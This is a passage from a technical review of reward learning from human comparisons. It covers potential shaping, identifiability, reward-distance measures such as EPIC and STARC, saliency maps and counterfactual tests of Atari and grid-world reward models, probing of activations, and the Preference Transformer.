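Some clips will start or end between the two steps, and these carry information about each step separately. A clip of 25 steps can overlap the lamp-and-door sequence in 26 positions, and 24 of them include both steps, so only about 8% separate the lamp from the door. If the door came ten steps after the lamp, 20 of 35 positions would separate them. Perfect raters with unlimited time would therefore settle the question, but a few hundred comparisons may include only a handful of useful clips. Single-step clips would separate every pair of events, but the 2017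 experiments showed that each comparison of single frames gives much less information.

Real raters may make the problem worse. If a clip ends just as the lamp lights up, a rater who knows what usually comes next may well give the agent credit for lighting it, as the Enduro raters did for progress towards passing a car. That credit moves the learned reward towards $(1, 0)$.

### Potential shaping

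The shift of credit from door to lamp is closely related to a change that is known to be harmless. A potential is a function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number. Potential shaping adds the discounted potential of the state an agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $s$ is the state before the action $a$, and $s'$ is the state after it. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding this term never changes which policies are best, in any environment. Over an infinite trajectory, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state, not on the agent's actions.

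In the lamp example, ignore discounting and let the potential be 1 while the lamp is lit and the agent has not yet gone through the door, and 0 otherwise. Lighting the lamp then earns 1 instead of 0, and going through the door earns 0 instead of 1. This is the reward $(1, 0)$, except that the agent also loses 1 if the lamp goes out before the agent goes through the door. Pressing the button while the lamp is lit earns nothing. The agent therefore gains nothing extra by pressing it repeatedly. The harmless and harmful versions of $(1, 0)$ differ only in their rewards for events that no clip contains.

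Gleave and colleagues point out that a constant reward $c$ in an endless discounted task is also a form of shaping, with potential $c/(\gamma-1)$ in every state. But in an episode that can end, the final state must have zero potential. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) states this condition for finite episodes. Using the same nonzero potential in every state violates it, so the constant reward is no longer harmless.

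Comparisons can in principle rule out a wrong potential. Without discounting, the added terms over a clip from $s_0$ to $s_n$ are

$$\big(\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\big(\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots+\big(\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_{n-1})\big)=\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Without discounting, the potentials of the middle states cancel when the shaping terms are summed over a clip, leaving only the change in potential from start to finish. Shaping changes the predicted preference between two clips whenever this change differs between them, and a perfect rater's answers would reveal the error. A rater who judges by regret gives answers that fit the true reward shaped by $V^*$, so in that case the shaping comes from the rater. With the 1% discount of the 2017 Atari agents, the sum in the comparison formula also loses 1% of the potential of each state the agent enters, or about a quarter of the average potential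 over 25 steps.

This only works for states that appear in clips. In other states, the potential and the rest of the reward can take any value. Even in states that do appear, the clip length can leave part of the potential undetermined. If a running robot's stride lasted exactly as long as a clip, each clip would end at the same point of the stride where it started, and a potential that depended only on that point would not change any of the comparisons.

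### What can be proved

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what several kinds of data, including comparisons, leave undetermined about the reward. They assume finitely many states and actions, a state that the learner fully observes, tasks that never end, and a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. They also assume unlimited data from raters who follow the model and compare discounted sums of reward.

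| What raters compare | How they choose | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of any length | Bradley-Terry | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Whole trajectories from a starting state | Bradley-Terry | Rewards for unreachable steps; shaping with the same potential in all starting states |
| Clips of any length | Always the higher sum | Rewards for impossible steps; scale; in some environments, much more |
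| Whole trajectories from a starting state | Always the higher sum | At least the scale, rewards for unreachable steps and the same shaping as above |

The first result rules out any ambiguity from an added constant or from shaping steps that can happen, but it depends on a comparison nobody makes in practice. If clips can have any length, a rater can compare a single step with an empty clip, and the odds of preferring the step reveal its reward directly. If all clips have the same length, this comparison is impossible, and adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the preferences. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limits on clip length to future work.

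The result also assumes the raters' reliability, $\beta$, is known. If the raters' $\beta$ is 2 but the model is fitted as if it were 1, the learned rewards will be twice as large as the true ones. The size of a learned reward therefore depends both on how consistent the raters were and on how much they cared about what they saw.

As the example of the safe option and the gamble showed in the previous section, raters who never err reveal less about the reward than raters who err in the way the reward model assumes. In the worst environments, perfect answers determine only the order of the single-step rewards and which of them are zero. The program that supplied the synthetic labels in 2017 never erred, so experiments with such labels belong in the third row of the table, although their reward models are trained as if the first row applied.

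Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the agent stays in the environment where the clips came from. Skalse and colleagues show that any reward consistent with unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons leads to an optimal policy there. Error-free comparisons do not guarantee this when the environment involves chance. If the environment changes, the guarantee can fail for Bradley-Terry comparisons too. For example, if a door was locked in all the training clips, walking through it was impossible, so the comparisons did not constrain the reward for that step. If the door is later unlocked, the reward learned for walking through it depends mostly on the learning algorithm's biases, as the researchers say happens when environments differ greatly in their reachable states.

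### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Subtracting one reward from another is a poor way to compare them, because some differences don't affect which behaviour they favour. Doubling a reward moves it far from the original but leaves the favoured behaviour unchanged. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a very small reward and its negative are close together but favour opposite behaviour. A fair comparison first has to remove the differences that don't affect behaviour.

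Gleave and colleagues developed the first measure that does this without training an agent. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from chosen distributions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those draws. If the potential of $s$ rises by 5, the reward for every step out of $s$ falls by 5. The average reward for leaving $s$ also falls by 5, and the formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The first term in the brackets cancels changes in the potential of $s'$ in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

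EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of steps and converts it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The scale of the rewards doesn't affect the correlation. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 (not 0.5) for unrelated rewards, and 1 for exact opposites.

In one small grid world, a reward given only at the goal and a shaped version spread over many moves look different, but their distance is 0. In a second grid world, one reward favours a path along the middle row and the other puts a cliff beside that path. Both lead to the same route if moves always succeed, but their distance is 0.27. The difference matters when the agent may slip, because the agent then does better by keeping away from the cliff.

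The result depends on which steps go into the correlation. Gleave and colleagues show this with a reward they call Mirage, for an agent that has to get around a wall to a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on random steps and practically zero on an expert's steps. On a mixture of the two, the distance was 0.397, because the mixture included trips around the wall that strayed from the goal. An agent trained on Mirage performed very badly. The researchers recommend covering a broad range of plausible steps, but nobody knows in advance where a learned reward will be too high.

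They also proved that as the EPIC distance between two rewards shrinks to zero, so does the loss from following the optimal policy for one when the other is the true reward. Their bound on this loss includes a factor that is larger when the steps used to measure the distance under-represent those the agents will take. With evenly spread steps, 100 states and 4 actions, this factor is at most 40,000, so a small but non-zero distance may guarantee very little.

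### Impossible steps and known environments

EPIC draws the states before and after a step independently, so many of the steps it evaluates could never happen. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) calculates that a ten-by-ten grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of those moves. A hand-written reward has sensible values for the impossible moves, but a learned reward may have arbitrary ones because no comparison included them.

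Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, propose a measure called DARD, which uses a model of the environment to draw next states that are possible or nearly possible. They tested it on rewards that networks learned from synthetic comparisons based on the true return, using numerical state features rather than images. In a task where an agent steers between bouncing balls, the EPIC distance between the preference-trained reward and the true reward was 0.697 on steps taken at random, almost the distance expected for an unrelated reward. Yet an agent trained on the learned reward earned 10.8, compared with 9.6 for one trained on the true reward. The DARD distance was 0.110. The test somewhat favours DARD, because the researchers deliberately chose input features for this task that become unreliable on impossible steps.

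On Reacher, the robot-arm task, the preference-trained reward was worse. Agents trained on it earned 32.8, compared with 82.3 for a reward fitted directly to numerical labels. EPIC wrongly gave the preference-trained reward the smaller distance (0.165, against 0.182 for the fitted one), while DARD ranked the two correctly (0.064 and 0.050). But DARD's distance for the bad reward on Reacher was smaller than its distance for the good reward in the bouncing-balls task, so its values seem useful for ranking rewards within a task but not for comparing them across tasks. Wulfe and colleagues also warn against using DARD where all nearby steps earn nearly the same reward, because it then measures mostly noise.

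STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of measures that ties the comparison more closely to behaviour. Skalse and colleagues start from the fact that, in a given environment, two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ by shaping, positive scaling and one further change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Paying 1 whichever way a coin lands, for example, is equivalent to paying 2 for heads and nothing for tails. EPIC and DARD do not remove this last difference. One STARC measure does so by replacing each reward with

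$$\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the total discounted reward that some fixed policy $\pi$ expects from $s$. It then rescales the results to a common size and measures the distance between them. Skalse and colleagues prove that such distances bound the worst-case loss from optimising the wrong reward, both from above and from below. By their definition of that loss, EPIC does neither.

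They describe STARC as needing little computation. Nyanhongo and colleagues disagree, at least about the versions that use $V^\pi$, since estimating it in a large environment can take about as much computation as the training these measures were meant to avoid. Their own measure, SRRD, adds further averages to EPIC's standard form so that it works better when data cover only a small part of the possible steps. They report that it groups rewards from the same agent together more reliably than earlier measures, but in that experiment they inferred the rewards from agents' behaviour, not from comparisons.

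### Reading a learned reward

All these measures compare one reward with another, and outside benchmarks the true reward is usually unavailable. Someone who wants to know what a reward model favours then has to look at its outputs, which can mislead. Two models may give very different numbers at every step and still favour the same behaviour, which is why Jenner and Gleave simplify a reward into an equivalent form before inspecting it. Two models may also agree on every clip but disagree when an agent does something new.

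A high output at one moment therefore doesn't show that the moment is wanted for its own sake. The total over a loop is more informative. When an agent returns to its starting state, undiscounted shaping adds nothing to the total, because the first and last potentials are equal. If the model gives 1 when the lamp lights up, we also need to know its output when the lamp goes out again with the door still unused. An output of −1 would cancel the 1, while an output of 0 would let the agent keep gaining reward by pressing the button repeatedly. Measuring this second output requires an input that was not in the training clips.

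## Which parts of the picture does a learned reward respond to?

To test whether a reward model responds to a particular object, such as a lamp, researchers must first suspect that the object matters. An Atari reward model takes thousands of brightness values at every time step, and any of them could influence its output. Saliency maps narrow the search by showing, for one input at a time, how strongly the output depends on each part of the picture. Researchers can then construct inputs to test guesses the maps suggest.

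### Slopes, blurs and constructed inputs

A gradient saliency map shows how fast the predicted reward $\hat r$ would change if each pixel alone became slightly brighter. For pixel $i$ with brightness $x_i$, this is the size of $\partial \hat r/\partial x_i$. Michaud and colleagues used this method on small grid worlds, where a single pixel can be a whole object.

A gradient map can miss something the reward depends on, because a gradient measures only the effect of small changes. Suppose the reward depends only on the brightness $x$ of one warning light, through $\hat r = 1/(1+e^{-10(x-0.5)})$. Turning the light from fully on ($x=1$) to off ($x=0$) lowers the reward from 0.993 to 0.007. But the slope at $x=1$ is only about 0.07, compared with 2.5 at $x=0.5$, so a gradient map of a frame with the light on would show almost nothing there.

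Occlusion makes a larger change by hiding a whole region of the picture. A program runs the reward model with and without the region hidden and records the difference, $|\hat r(x)-\hat r(x^{(k)})|$, where $x^{(k)}$ is the input with region $k$ hidden. Repeating this across the screen produces a heat map. For Atari, Michaud and colleagues blurred each region, which removes precise positions and, since the model receives four frames, information about movement. Painting over the region in the background colour removes the object itself. The two methods can give different results in Breakout, because a blurred brick is still a patch of roughly the right brightness, while a painted-over brick looks much like one that the ball has already knocked out.

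Heat maps of this kind show how much an object matters, but not whether it raises or lowers the reward, or which of its properties counts. Counterfactual inputs can show both. Michaud and colleagues give the example of a car with a dashboard indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. A model might learn to reward braking when the indicator is on, although the driver brakes because of the traffic. To find out, a researcher could switch the indicator off and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. Each counterfactual input takes time to make and tests only one guess, so the researchers recommend using heat maps to form guesses and counterfactual inputs to test them. Several other attribution methods they tried, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, performed poorly on their reward models.

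### Maps for rewards learned from ranked games

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, drew occlusion maps for eight Atari games. Their method, T-REX, learns a reward from ranked recordings of play, using the same Bradley-Terry loss as Christiano and colleagues. For each game, they recorded 12 playthroughs by an agent at successive stages of its training and ranked them by true return, so the labels used for these maps are synthetic. The reward model received stacks of four frames with the score and remaining lives blacked out.

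T-REX's labels are coarser than the ones Christiano and colleagues used. T-REX cuts clips of 50 to 100 observations from two games and labels the clip from the higher-ranked game as better, whatever happens in it. For Enduro, T-REX used whole games, keeping only every third to sixth frame, because agents trained with short clips scored no points.

The team made the maps by moving a 3-by-3-pixel patch of background colour across each frame and recording how much the predicted reward changed. They also searched a larger set of recorded games for the frames with the highest and lowest predicted reward. The last column of the table gives the true score of agents trained on the learned reward, averaged over 30 games for the best of three runs.

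| Game | Highest predicted reward | Lowest predicted reward | What mattered most | Best ranked game | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Player destroys an enemy ship | Enemy shot destroys the player's ship | Enemy ships, shots | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | Many bricks gone, ball heading for another | No bricks gone | Remaining bricks; some weight on ball and paddle | 32 | 221 |
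| Enduro | Player passes a car | Player falls behind | Player's car, road edges, other cars, odometer | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | Hard to interpret | Bomb kills the player's character | Character, walls, explosion | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | Not described | Not described | Ball; some weight on paddles | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | Second level | Hard to interpret | Various stairs, with no clear meaning | 800 | 32,346 |
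| Seaquest | Submarine fairly safe | Enemy about to hit the submarine | Nearby enemies, submarine | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | All aliens gone, barriers intact | Start of the game | Barriers, aliens | 600 | 1,033 |

The Breakout model may put weight on the bricks because it has learned that later-looking screens are better. When T-REX pairs two clips, the clip from the better game never starts earlier in play than the clip from the worse one (Enduro is again the exception). Brown and colleagues found that this worked better than random pairing, and they note that it encourages rewards that rise as a game progresses. Bricks disappear as Breakout goes on, and the highest-reward frames in Q\*bert and Space Invaders also show advanced stages, so those models may have learned the same rule. The rule is useful in these games and can extend beyond the training data. The Space Invaders model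 gave its highest reward to a cleared screen, which none of the 12 ranked games contained. But a map can't distinguish a preference for later-looking screens from credit for hitting bricks. Testing the model on a constructed Breakout screen with few bricks left and the ball already past the paddle would be more informative.

Brown and colleagues plausibly conclude that the networks seem to be learning relevant features, but a bad reward can use relevant features too. The Hero map highlights the character, the explosion and the wall that the bomb should have destroyed, yet the agent trained on that reward scored nothing. In Pong, the model responded mainly to the ball, but its reward favoured long games without a clear win or loss.

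The Enduro map suggests that the predicted reward still depended partly on the odometer, even though the team had masked the bottom half of the dashboard to hide the car's position in the race. The odometer shows distance travelled, which can separate good games from bad ones even if the model does not respond to overtaking.

The team also trained reward models on human rankings. For each pair of recorded games, they collected six answers from Mechanical Turk workers and used the most common one. These labels agreed with the true ranking for 88% of the usable pairs in Breakout but only 59% in Enduro. The Breakout agent then scored 253, slightly more than with the synthetic ranking, while the Enduro agent scored almost nothing. The maps come from the models trained on true returns, so they don't show what the human-trained Enduro model responded to.

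### The wrong rule in a grid world

Michaud and colleagues went further than Brown and colleagues by testing the guesses they drew from their maps. However, they trained all their models by regression on the true reward for each step of an expert agent's play, not on comparisons. This should be easier than learning from people's choices, and rater mistakes can't explain any errors. A model trained on comparisons might learn different shortcuts.

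Their first grid world is an 11-by-11-pixel greyscale image containing an agent and a goal block. The goal appears at random in the top left or bottom right, and the agent earns 1 when it covers the goal and 0 otherwise. The reward model received the images from before and after each step. The true rule uses both, since the first shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent has covered it. But nearly all the large gradients were in the second image.

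The researchers guessed that the model gave 1 if no goal was visible after the step and 0 if one was. In the training images, this rule always agrees with the true rule, which rewards reaching a goal, because the goal disappears from view only when the agent covers it. To tell the two rules apart, the researchers edited the images by hand. When they removed the goal, the model's output was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal and put the agent on one of the two, the output was close to 0 instead of 1. When they added many goals, it was strongly negative. So the model had learned to subtract reward for visible goals rather than add reward for reaching one.

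The team then built a new environment with goals in both corners. The true reward was 1 when the agent reached a goal and 0 the rest of the time. The learned reward was about 0 when the agent reached a goal, because the other goal remained visible, and slightly negative the rest of the time, because both goals were visible. Reaching a goal still earned more than not reaching one, and agents trained on the learned reward earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward.

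A learned reward that responds to goals disappearing would not work in every environment. Michaud and colleagues imagine an environment with an object that removes every goal when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would head for that object and earn no true reward.

### The score display in Seaquest

For the Atari models, Michaud and colleagues left the score on the screen and again trained them by regression on the true reward. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, blurring the score display changed the predicted reward most consistently. The model can detect scoring without recognizing the digits, because any change in them across the four frames means that the player has just scored.

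Breakout also displays a score, but its reward model responded mainly to the ball. This is because Breakout updates the display one step after the reward, while Seaquest updates it in the same step. When the reward arrives in Breakout, the display still shows the old score, so the model has to rely on another clue, such as a ball close to the bricks and moving towards them.

The researchers tested whether the reward models relied on the score shown on the screen by removing it without retraining the models. The Breakout model's output stayed the same, still giving 0 or 1 at the right times. The Seaquest model's output became much noisier. They then trained new agents with and without the score on the screen. Both groups used the same reward models, which had learned with the score visible.

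| Game | Score on screen | Return with true reward | Return with learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Yes | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | No | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Yes | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | No | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Removing the score from Seaquest reduced the return by 24% with the learned reward and by 47% with the true reward. The true reward doesn't depend on the display, so a change in the reward can't explain the 47% drop. The agents may have used the score to choose actions, or the drop may be due to chance, since Michaud and colleagues give a single return for each case. The learned Seaquest reward remained usable without the feature that had mattered most in its map. The Breakout model responded to the ball, as one would hope, and was unaffected by the missing score, but without the score its agent earned only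 about a third as much as the agent with the true reward.

Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score when testing reward learning on Atari, as Christiano and colleagues had already done in 2017. Brown and colleagues had removed it too, because they worried that a network might learn to count the score's digits. Counting digits would work well with T-REX's labels, since a long score is a sign of a good game. Brown and colleagues also covered the oxygen meter and the number of rescued divers in Seaquest, and the power level and inventory in Hero.

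In *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2023) report that Atari reward models often rely mainly on the score, and they too mask it, both when training the reward model and when using it. Their labels came from a program that added random actions to an agent's play and ranked the noisier games lower. Masking works well in a benchmark whose display is known, but someone has to think of each shortcut beforehand.

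### Changes that don't affect behaviour

Saliency maps treat every change in output as equally important, although some changes don't affect what the agent does. Suppose a reward gives 0, 0.9 and 1 for reaching three places. Multiplying these values by 100 gives 0, 90 and 100, but the agent still goes to the third place. Swapping 0.9 and 1 changes two outputs by only 0.1, but it sends the agent to the second place. A map that measures the size of changes would make the multiplication look far more important than the swap.

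Potential shaping causes the same trouble, since a lamp can show up brightly in a saliency map even when its rewards cancel out. Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative because these detect major differences along with many irrelevant ones. They suggest building on measures such as EPIC, which ignore some harmless differences. But they warn that their methods are not guaranteed to find every problem, so a map that shows no problems doesn't establish that a reward is safe to optimise.

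### Explanations that outrun the maps

People also tend to infer more from saliency maps than the maps support. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims based on saliency maps from papers on trained agents. Forty of them proposed explanations of the agent's behaviour, but the papers backed up only three with further experiments.

Atrey and colleagues tested explanations of this kind in Toybox, a set of versions of Atari games whose state researchers can edit. In Breakout, one agent's saliency map was bright around a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at such tunnels. If it had, the bright area should have moved with the gap when the researchers shifted the bricks. Instead, the saliency weakened when they shifted the bricks to the left and strengthened when they shifted them to the right, so it depended on where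 the gap was.

In Amidar, a maze game, the score was often as salient as the player's character. When the researchers reset the displayed score, randomised it, froze it or made it count down, the agent played worse to different degrees, but the score's saliency hardly changed. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed practically no relationship between an enemy's saliency and its distance from the player, although enemies had seemed more salient when they were close. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect on their saliency.

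These experiments concern policies, but the lesson also applies to Brown and colleagues' claim that the Seaquest reward model focuses on nearby enemies. They could test this by moving an enemy away from the submarine and measuring how the enemy's influence on the predicted reward changes. A reward model should be easier to test than a policy, because it outputs one number for a few frames rather than a long series of actions.

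Atrey and colleagues also point out that blurring or painting over a region produces pictures the game never would. A network's response to such a picture may be arbitrary. They prefer to change the game's state and have the game render the screen. Michaud and colleagues' hand-edited grids don't meet this standard, but their two-goal environment does, and the model behaved there as their proposed rule predicts.

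In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) try to make saliency maps of agents more reliable. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and average the totals over a fixed set of inputs. Because the inputs stay the same during training, any change in the totals must come from the network rather than from features of the picture, such as a sharp edge. They also compare agents trained under different conditions, repeat the analysis with other saliency methods and check the results against behaviour. Researchers could apply the same procedure to a reward model.

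It might also be useful to have a single number for how much a reward model relies on irrelevant parts of the image. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) mask parts of the images given to robot policies and calculate how much of the influence on the policy's actions comes from irrelevant regions. They report that this share predicts how well a policy generalises. It would probably be a weaker guide for a reward model, because the Seaquest model would have done badly on this measure but still trained a passable agent without the score.

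### Comparing two courses of action

In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) change the agent's behaviour instead of the picture. Each explanation shows two short trajectories that start from the same situation, with the average reward the model gives each. In their example, a car that drives straight gets 4 and a car that swerves towards the other lane gets 2, so a reader might guess that the model penalises swerving or getting close to that lane. Every situation in the alternative trajectory can occur, because a sequence of actions leads to it.

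A program has to choose which alternative to show. Wehner and colleagues score each candidate on six criteria and add up the results with adjustable weights:

- The two rewards differ a lot.
- The two trajectories are otherwise similar.
- The pair differs from earlier explanations.
- The starting point is one where the agent's policy strongly favours some actions.
- The alternative earns a high reward compared with the original, which makes it more like something a trained agent would do.
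- Both trajectories are short.

The main algorithm is a tree search. From each point in a recorded trajectory, it tries possible actions, completes the alternatives at random, scores them and builds on the most promising ones. A simpler algorithm deviates from the recording three times and then follows the agent's policy. The tree search found alternatives with higher scores but took about 15 seconds per explanation, compared with about 5 for the simpler algorithm.

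Wehner and colleagues explained a reward learned from demonstrations rather than comparisons. An agent trained on the true reward provided 1,000 demonstrations, and no person supplied demonstrations or labels. The task was set in a grid world representing a burning building, where the agent has to rescue people and reduce the fire. The researchers learned the reward with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward function and a policy against each other until the policy's behaviour resembles the demonstrations.

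The researchers tested the explanations on a small neural network instead of on people. The network received 46 hand-chosen features of each trajectory, such as the average distance from an object, and learned from 800 explanations to predict the average rewards and the difference between them. The researchers then compared its predictions with the reward model's actual rewards on new explanations. The tree search gave the best results, and random alternatives were much worse. But even the best correlations were no higher than 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most about 36% of the variation in reward. Wehner and colleagues suggest that the network may have had too few examples or that the 46 features may have left out information. The learned reward was also noisy and often differed between situations that looked alike.

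A human reader wouldn't study 800 explanations, but would already know something about fires and rescues. For the stand-in, a large difference in reward was the most useful criterion, and shortness mattered little or not at all. People can follow only a few changes at a time, as the researchers point out, so short explanations may help them much more.

Potential shaping can also mislead human readers here. An alternative trajectory can get a higher reward just because it ends with the lamp lit. When rewards are not discounted, comparing trajectories of the same length that end in the same state avoids this.

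Wehner and colleagues call for a study with human users. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes one that uses a real robot arm but tests a different kind of explanation. The robot explains its learned reward in terms of features and asks people for corrective demonstrations. The researchers judge the explanations by fitting a new reward to each participant's demonstrations and measuring how well the trajectories selected with that reward score on the true reward. This is a more practical test than asking people to predict rewards, although these rewards also come from demonstrations, not comparisons.

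### Reward models that take video

*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, calls the interpretability of reward models an open problem and says that most are treated as black boxes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) applies the same logic as the edited grids to text. It tests explanations of text reward models by rewriting an answer to remove a suspected feature while changing the rest as little as possible. Doing the same for video means removing an object or a movement from every frame without leaving other traces.

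Gradients are easier to apply to video. *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a vision-language model a video and a question about it, and bases the reward on the probability the model assigns to a fixed reference answer. The researchers calculate how sensitive this reward is to each part of the video and use the resulting maps to decide which parts should get credit during training. The maps change with the question, as they should if they reflect the reward and not just the most eye-catching parts of the video. But the researchers describe the maps as local and specific to the model, and say that they do not identify causes. The reward model also had not learned from human comparisons of clips.

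*RoboReward* (2026) examines mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model that can score videos of robots. The model gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey it should have placed on the towel below, and only 2 out of 5 to one that had opened a drawer successfully. To check whether the model was hallucinating events, the researchers had it describe the videos in detail. A wrong description would suggest that the model had misperceived the scene, but a correct one would not show which frames or objects had determined the score. Scoring the video again with the monkey, the towel or the final frames hidden would test that more directly.

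## What is known about the representations inside a reward model?

Hiding an object in a video can show that the reward depends on it, but not how the network computes that reward. In Breakout, erasing the ball would change the output whether the model detects an imminent hit or only responds to a bright spot. To tell which, researchers have to examine the network's activations, the numbers its hidden units produce for each input.

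### Depending on a feature, carrying it and using it

Researchers might claim that the reward depends on a feature such as an imminent hit, that the activations encode that feature, or that the network uses it to compute the reward. Each claim needs different evidence. The first is only about inputs and outputs, so saliency maps can suggest it and researchers can test it by altering the inputs.

A probe tests whether a network's activations carry a feature, such as the position of a ball in the video. Researchers freeze the network, record its activations on many inputs, and train a simple classifier to predict the feature from them. If the classifier works on new inputs, the activations contain the information, but the reward model may not have learned to represent it. The ball's position is already in the pixels, and even a network with random weights preserves much of its input. A flexible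 probe can also learn to compute the feature itself. Researchers therefore need controls, such as training the same probe on an untrained copy of the network or on arbitrary labels (for example, a random yes or no for each ball position). If the probe does almost as well in these cases, its success is weak evidence about what the reward model learned.

A network can also carry a feature without using it. In the 2017 Atari reward models, the last hidden layer has 64 units, and the reward is a weighted sum of their activations. Write $h$ for the activations, $v$ for the weights and $b$ for a constant, so that $\hat r = v\cdot h + b$. Suppose a probe finds the feature along a direction $u$ of length 1. Removing that direction from the activations gives

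$$h' = h - (u\cdot h)\,u, \qquad \hat r(h') - \hat r(h) = -(u\cdot h)(v\cdot u).$$

If $u$ is perpendicular to $v$, the reward doesn't change. The directions perpendicular to $v$ span 63 of the layer's 64 dimensions, so the layer can hold a lot of information that never affects the reward.

To test whether a reward model uses a feature represented in its activations, researchers have to change the activations, run the rest of the network and see how the reward changes. The evidence is good if the reward changes as it would if the feature changed in the scene, and if equally large changes to the activations in other directions affect the reward less. Very large changes are less informative because they can produce activations that no real input would.

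### A reward model with a memory

The 2017 reward models score each moment from the current state or the last few frames, so their scores cannot reflect how many times a robot has already flipped. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) introduced a reward model that can use everything earlier in the clip and also gives each moment a weight. The model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions in a sequence.

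The first part of the model only looks backwards. For each step $t$, it combines the states and actions up to $t$ and outputs a reward $\hat r_t$. The second part compares all $H$ steps of the clip with one another and outputs the weights:

$$w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_t)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(q_i\cdot k_{t'})}.$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_t$ are lists of numbers that the network computes for steps $i$ and $t$. For each step $i$, the network divides a total weight of 1 among all the steps, and $w_t$ is the average share step $t$ receives. The clip's score is $\sum_t w_t \hat r_t$, which replaces the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry formula. In a clip of 100 steps, the length Kim and colleagues used, equal weights would be 0.01 each.

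The researchers watched three-second videos and labelled 100 to 1,000 comparisons per dataset themselves, while the model received state variables and actions. Agents then used the learned reward to learn from recorded behaviour. The researchers compared their model with a standard one that used only the current step and with an LSTM (an older type of network with a memory) that weighted all steps equally. The table gives average scores over four datasets per group. For the maze and walking tasks, random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. For the robot arm, the score is the percentage of successes.

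| Tasks | Labels | Current step only | LSTM | Preference Transformer | Agent with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | Scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Walking and hopping | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Walking and hopping | Scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |
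| Robot arm | Scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 | 78.6 |

With human labels, the Preference Transformer did best on average in every group, and in nine of the twelve datasets. Its large advantage in the maze can't come only from imitating human judgement, because it also appeared with scripted labels, which a program made by adding up the true reward with equal weights and no memory. The results therefore don't establish that people judge clips by their history, or that the model captures how they do it. Kim and colleagues suggest that the history helps the model learn a reward that is easier to learn from.

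A one-legged robot provides better evidence that history matters. It learned to do two backflips in a single jump from 300 human comparisons, but an agent whose reward depended only on the current step failed to learn this. The reward has to distinguish the first rotation from the second, but the robot can be in much the same position in both.

### What the attention weights show

Kim and colleagues plotted the rewards and weights for two clips from the large maze. In one, the robot turned right towards the goal. The weight spiked at the turn, and the reward rose as the robot approached the goal. In the other, the robot got stuck in a corner and flipped over, and the weight spiked and the reward fell at the flip. The drop in reward fits the instructions, which told raters to mark down a fallen robot even if it was closer to the goal. The researchers conclude that the model identifies the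 events critical to human decisions.

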